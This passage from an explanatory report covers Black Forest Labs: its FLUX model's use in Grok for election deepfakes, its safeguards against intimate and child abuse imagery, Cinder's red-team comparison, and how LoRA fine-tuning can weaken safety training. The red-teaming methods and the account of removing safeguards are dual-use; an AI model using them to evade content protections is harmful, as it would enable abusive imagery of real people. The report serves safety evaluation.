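Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, to regulate X's Grok-2 over election deepfakes. The commission's leadership pointed to the constitutional protection of free speech, according to the summary in the OECD's *House Democrats urge FEC to regulate X’s Grok-2 over election deepfakes* (2024).

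Midha, the investor on Black Forest Labs' board, publicly took xAI's side. TechCrunch reported that he had posted comparisons between Grok's pictures and those of Google's Gemini, and had praised xAI's team for its choice. Gemini had drawn criticism for adding racial diversity to historical scenes where it didn't belong. This was a fair point about historical accuracy, but it didn't address the complaint that people could use Grok to fabricate evidence of election fraud.

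### Who controlled the safeguards?

The maker of an image model can build in safeguards by choosing the training data and training the model not to produce certain things. Whoever runs the service can check prompts before they reach the model and pictures before they reach the user. The platform where people post the pictures can remove them or suspend accounts. In Grok's case, Black Forest Labs controlled the model's training, and Musk's companies controlled at least most of the other safeguards.

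A service's operator can add filters without the model maker's help. Nvidia hosts FLUX.2 klein 4B with its own filter, Cosmos-1.0 Guardrail, according to NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*. xAI could have put a similar filter in front of FLUX.1. The refusal The Verge received suggests that some filtering was in place, and that whoever set it up was more concerned about nudity than elections.

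Black Forest Labs' ability to intervene depended on where the model ran. If xAI sent prompts to Black Forest Labs' servers, Black Forest Labs could have refused some of them. If xAI ran the weights on its own machines, Black Forest Labs could only have changed the model or relied on the contract. The two companies have not published their agreement.

Another customer of Black Forest Labs, the American company Invoke, offered FLUX.1 dev in its image-making software and made its own customers accept separate terms for the model. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025) applies to anyone who buys a plan that includes FLUX. A supplier can use such terms to pass its rules down to people it never deals with, and can end its contract with the intermediary if the intermediary fails to enforce them. That threat would be serious because the intermediary would have to delete the model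 when its licence ended.

These documents date from after the Grok launch, so they show what terms Black Forest Labs can ask for but not which ones it asked of xAI. Large customers may also get different terms, because Black Forest Labs' *Website and FLUX Terms of Service* (2026) gives precedence to a separate contract where one exists. The company was probably in a poor position to insist on strict conditions in August 2024, since it had only just introduced itself to the public and xAI could quickly offer FLUX to X's users.

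Black Forest Labs had enough information to act, because Grok's users were posting their images in public and the press was writing about them within days. A count of images, the example of usage data in the current self-hosting terms, would not alone have shown what the images depicted. FLUX stayed in Grok until December, a month after the election. Black Forest Labs may have pressed xAI for changes in private. The inconsistent refusals that Shah found would fit that, but they would equally fit xAI acting alone.

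Move the Needle, writing about the release of Klein two years later, notes that developers remain responsible for how they deploy the model. This is mostly true of Grok, where xAI was in the best position to stop a given picture, and xAI deserves more of the blame. But Black Forest Labs chose xAI as a customer and supplied a model that could produce convincing pictures of both candidates.

### The end of the partnership

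In December 2024, xAI replaced FLUX in Grok with its own image model, Aurora. As far as is known, FLUX was therefore not involved in the later scandals over Grok's images, including the sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026.

xAI seems to have wanted to work with the company again. In April 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that Black Forest Labs had turned down a new request from xAI because working with it was operationally too difficult. Safety was not the reported reason. People involved in such a decision may have several motives and mention only one, but on this evidence the refusal says little about how the company judges the risks a customer poses.

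Turning a customer away is still a supplier's most effective safeguard, because it doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation afterwards. But Black Forest Labs can do this only with models it keeps closed or restricts by licence, not with models such as FLUX.2 klein 4B, which xAI can run without permission.

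## What do its leaders say about safety and misuse, and what do tests show?

Robin Rombach argues that AI is safer when many people can inspect and run it than when a few companies control it. He accepts that this creates a problem for image models, because people can alter an open model to make sexual pictures of others, and nobody can recall copies of the model. Black Forest Labs tries to reduce that risk before releasing a model. In tests it published in February 2026, its open models resisted requests for such pictures much better than other companies' open models. The tests didn't cover altered versions.

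### Rombach's case for open models

In June 2026 Rombach spoke to the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies. His speech, published in Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), was largely about economic power. He expects visual models to become "critical economic infrastructure" and wants businesses to be able to build their own systems instead of renting them from a few suppliers. He also said open technology makes AI more transparent and countries less dependent on others.

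Rombach conceded that people can misuse or modify open models to make "unlawful and deeply harmful content", and that the models are hard to withdraw after release. Black Forest Labs counts more than 400 million downloads for three models its founding team worked on. Stable Diffusion is apparently one of the three, so Air Street was probably wrong to attribute all of the downloads to FLUX.

He asked governments for safety tools, evaluation standards and "targeted regulation", citing the new legal strategies against sexual deepfakes in the United States, the European Union and Britain as an example. This suggests that he prefers laws against particular harms to limits on open release. He warned that "a climate of fear around open technology" would leave the world dependent on a few firms.

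The argument suits a company that uses free downloads to find customers, but part of it is sound. Outside researchers can test an open model for as long as they like without its maker's permission, and the maker can't quietly change it. Researchers still can't see what it was trained on, as the gaps in Black Forest Labs' data disclosures show.

In September, Rombach responded to recent tests in which AI systems had got round safety controls, and to calls from some industry leaders for slower development. He said it was fundamentally wrong for only a few companies to control such an important technology, because effective oversight would be difficult. He also said that the main thing that would destroy humanity was stupidity, and that he wanted Europe to think more about AI's opportunities and less about its risks. These remarks come from 葉 (2026), *德國AI新創籲歐洲樂觀迎發展 開放模型兼顧安全與創新*, which summarises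 foreign press reports in Chinese.

Open models are also hard to oversee. A government can order a company to add a filter to a closed model or switch it off, but it can do little about copies of an open model on private computers. Which problem is worse depends on the harm. Open models are a reasonable answer to the fear that a few firms will gain too much power, but for someone whose classmate makes a fake nude picture of them, it matters more that nobody can withdraw the model. Rombach's remark about stupidity does little to support his case, since foolish people can download models too.

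Some of the people who want AI to slow down worry instead that people could lose control of it. *歐洲AI新創樂觀突圍 盼擺脫安全疑慮與美中差距* (康, 2026), another Chinese-language summary, reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Rombach's reported answer is about who should control AI, and neither it nor his G7 speech addresses the risk of losing control.

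He didn't discuss robots in that speech either, although the company announced its work with mimic at about the same time and has since offered a robot-control model for download. A robot can injure someone without anyone misusing it, and a filter for sexual pictures doesn't prevent that. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), revised in August, applies to "any actions or results" that the models produce on a user's behalf. That may cover a robot's movements, but a rule for users can't replace testing how the robot behaves near people.

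### Safeguards before and after release

Black Forest Labs' published safety work concentrates on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII is sexual or nude imagery of an identifiable person, including synthetic imagery, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. CSAM is sexual imagery of children, including synthetic imagery where the law covers it. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes measures against both at four stages: before the main training, after it, at release, and once people are using the model.

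The company first filters its training data to remove several categories of nude and pornographic material, as well as known child sexual abuse material. To filter out the abuse material, it works with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child protection charity that it joined in March 2025. The charity's Hash List holds more than 2.7 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and videos, according to IWF (2025). Software can compute a fingerprint for each file in a training set and discard any file whose fingerprint is on the list. This catches only material that someone has already identified. Black Forest Labs joined almost eight months after it released FLUX.1, so it could not have used its membership to filter that model's original training data, though it may have used other lists.

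Removing known CSAM from the training data would not be enough. Black Forest Labs says it follows the recommendations of Thorn, a child-safety non-profit. Thorn's *Three-Month Progress Report #3* explains that some models can combine things they learned separately, such as adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children, into abusive images that were never in the data. This risk is a good reason to filter out legal pornography too. In its EU disclosure for FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs described its images, video and audio as "safety-filtered" but did not say how much it had removed.

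After the main training, the company fine-tunes the model to suppress certain concepts, both when users type a request and when they upload a photograph to alter. It combines this with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce forbidden output. The company trains the model further on the weaknesses they find, and the testers try again.

ActiveFence, one of the outside firms that did this work, had specialists write hundreds of prompts by hand. Its case study, *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming*, reports that early versions of FLUX, before safety training, could produce sexually explicit images and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Every round of testing found critical risks. The case study is advertising for ActiveFence, which has an interest in showing that its tests find problems, and it doesn't include figures for how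 many prompts succeeded before or after the retraining.

The later safeguards depend heavily on where the model runs. The table uses details from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* to compare the company's own service with two sizes of FLUX.2 klein that anyone can download.

| Safeguard | Company's own service | Downloaded klein 9B | Downloaded klein 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data and safety fine-tuning | Built in | Built in | Built in |
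| Filters for prompts and pictures | The company runs them | The licence requires filters or manual review | The company encourages them |
| Signed label showing that AI made the picture | The company adds it | The operator has to add it | The operator has to add it |
| Contractual ban on abusive use | Yes | Yes | No |

The web page for klein 4B lists uses that Black Forest Labs forbids, including non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and the exploitation of children. But the page also says that nothing on it restricts or changes the model's licence, Apache 2.0, which contains no such bans. The company therefore has little contractual power to act against someone who abuses the model, although that person may still be breaking the law.

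Filters work when the operator of a service wants to stop abuse. On its own service, Black Forest Labs checks prompts, uploaded photographs and finished pictures, partly with filters from Microsoft and another supplier, Hive. NVIDIA's *FLUX.2-klein-4B* tells companies that host klein 4B to add content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls. But someone who downloads the model to make abusive pictures at home will leave the filters out.

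A person running a private copy of klein can also omit the signed label, which is data attached to the image file with a cryptographic signature that lets other websites check where the picture came from. They can do the same with the watermark hidden in the pixels, which klein's code includes as an example.

After release, Black Forest Labs watches for abuse on its own service and among outside developers. It can ban users, and it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. It also has a reporting relationship with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The company doesn't say how many people it has banned or how many of its takedown requests succeeded, so it is hard to judge how well these measures work.

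### The Cinder test

The best evidence on these safeguards comes from Cinder, an outside firm that Black Forest Labs hired to red-team its five open FLUX.2 models (dev and four versions of klein) before their release. Cinder also ran the same evaluation on popular open models from other companies.

The published comparison covers about 3,800 prompts. Some openly requested forbidden images, while others disguised the request or tried to build the image from harmless parts. Many attacks started from one or more uploaded photographs. Human labellers judged the results. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), they considered whether the picture showed someone undressed and still identifiable. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), they looked at apparent age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features, in line with legal definitions.

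Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the other open models. They also had 77 to 98% fewer than versions saved earlier in their development. The klein models, which the company expects people to run on their own computers most often, had the fewest vulnerabilities.

The comparison with earlier checkpoints is good evidence that the safety training works on an unaltered model, because the checkpoints are versions of the same model. The comparison with rival models is rougher because some of them could only make pictures from text, so Cinder couldn't test those with attacks that start from a photograph.

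Black Forest Labs also did not publish how often attempts succeed, the figure that would matter most to a potential victim. Its chart shows each model's failure rate only relative to that of Hunyuan Image 3.0, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that did worst in the test, so the company's claim is compatible with very different levels of risk. If Hunyuan produced a forbidden picture in half of all attempts, a model with a tenth of that rate would do so in 5% of attempts. Someone who tried 20 times would then have a 64% chance of at least one success, if each attempt were independent. If Hunyuan failed only 5% of the time, the other model would fail 0.5% of the time, and the chance over 20 attempts would be about 10%.

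The company commissioned the test, decided what it would cover and published the results itself. This would be a bigger problem with an anonymous tester, but Cinder could object publicly if Black Forest Labs misreported its work. Cinder looked for NCII and CSAM, so the results don't show whether the models would make fake election pictures like those FLUX.1 produced in Grok. Black Forest Labs lists filters on its own service for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include election deception.

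Rombach used the result in his G7 speech, where he said FLUX had over 10 times fewer of these vulnerabilities than open models from "other Big Tech firms". The result was largely about Chinese competitors. The firms Black Forest Labs had named in February were Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and it had described itself then as the only European or American lab releasing leading open models for visual generation. Many listeners would have thought of Silicon Valley companies such as Google and Meta instead.

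The company sensibly included rivals in the test, because it wanted to know the marginal risk of a release, meaning how much danger the new model adds to what people can already download. Someone who wants abusive pictures and has no technical skill will probably choose the model that refuses least, and in Cinder's results that isn't FLUX. The argument is weaker for someone who can remove a model's safeguards. FLUX makes more convincing pictures than many open alternatives, and the company has worked hard to keep a person's face recognisable from one edit to the next, so a fake made without the safeguards would be more believable.

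### What happens when someone alters the model

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that Cinder's evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification". This is the most important gap in the test, because the company encourages people to modify these models. It describes klein 4B Base as ideal for fine-tuning, and the model runs on a consumer graphics card with about 13 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face showed 229,349 downloads of that version in one month.

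Many people modify image models with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a small file that changes how a model behaves. Part of a model might be a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, or 16 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. A LoRA leaves the table as it is and trains two much thinner ones instead, for example 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000. Multiplying the two gives a table of the original size, which the software adds to the original weights:

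new weights = W + B · A

W is the original table, and B and A are the two thin ones. B and A together hold 128,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16 million in W, so a LoRA takes less memory to train and is easy to share. Most LoRAs are harmless and teach a model something like a drawing style or a company's product, but the same method can weaken a model's safeguards.

The company expects this to be harder with FLUX than with other models. It argues that its safeguards increase the expertise, data and computing power an abuser needs, and that sites such as Hugging Face and CivitAI are getting better at removing LoRAs made for NCII. CFG, a think tank, is much less optimistic about open models in general. In *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, it writes that people can remove the safeguards from these models "with minimal effort" and that thousands of stripped versions already circulate.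 CFG doesn't break that number down by model or say how many altered copies of FLUX people use for abuse. The examples it names, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, are better known for text.

Whether the company is right depends partly on whether filtering the training data or later fine-tuning does more to prevent misuse. If filtering kept the relevant material out, an abuser would need suitable pictures and longer training to teach it to the model. If the model learned the material anyway and fine-tuning only suppressed it, a little extra training might bring it back.

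Cinder's results suggest that the later fine-tuning matters a great deal. Black Forest Labs credits it with the whole 77 to 98% drop in vulnerabilities, which means the earlier checkpoints had about 4 to 50 times as many as the finished models. The data filter was already in place for those checkpoints. It may have prevented many other failures, but the models still learned enough to produce forbidden pictures. Much of the measured protection therefore comes from the kind of safeguard that further training seems most likely to undo.

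Testers could measure how well the protection lasts by trying to undo the safeguards in FLUX and rival models, using a fixed number of pictures and a fixed amount of computing time, and then counting the failures. They couldn't lawfully use abuse material, but they could use nude pictures of consenting adults to measure how quickly the suppressed concepts return. Rombach's call for common evaluation standards would be more useful if those standards included such a test.

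Websites can make harmful LoRAs harder to find through moderation, which probably stops some casual users. But they can't remove copies that people have already saved.

It isn't clear whether anyone ran a test like Cinder's on FLUX 3 Image Klein before its release in October 2026. Black Forest Labs promoted the model mainly for its picture quality, speed and low hardware requirements. The FLUX.2 results don't reliably predict how it would do, because the company trained FLUX 3 differently. This uncertainty matters because the new model can run on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, less than klein 4B Base needs.
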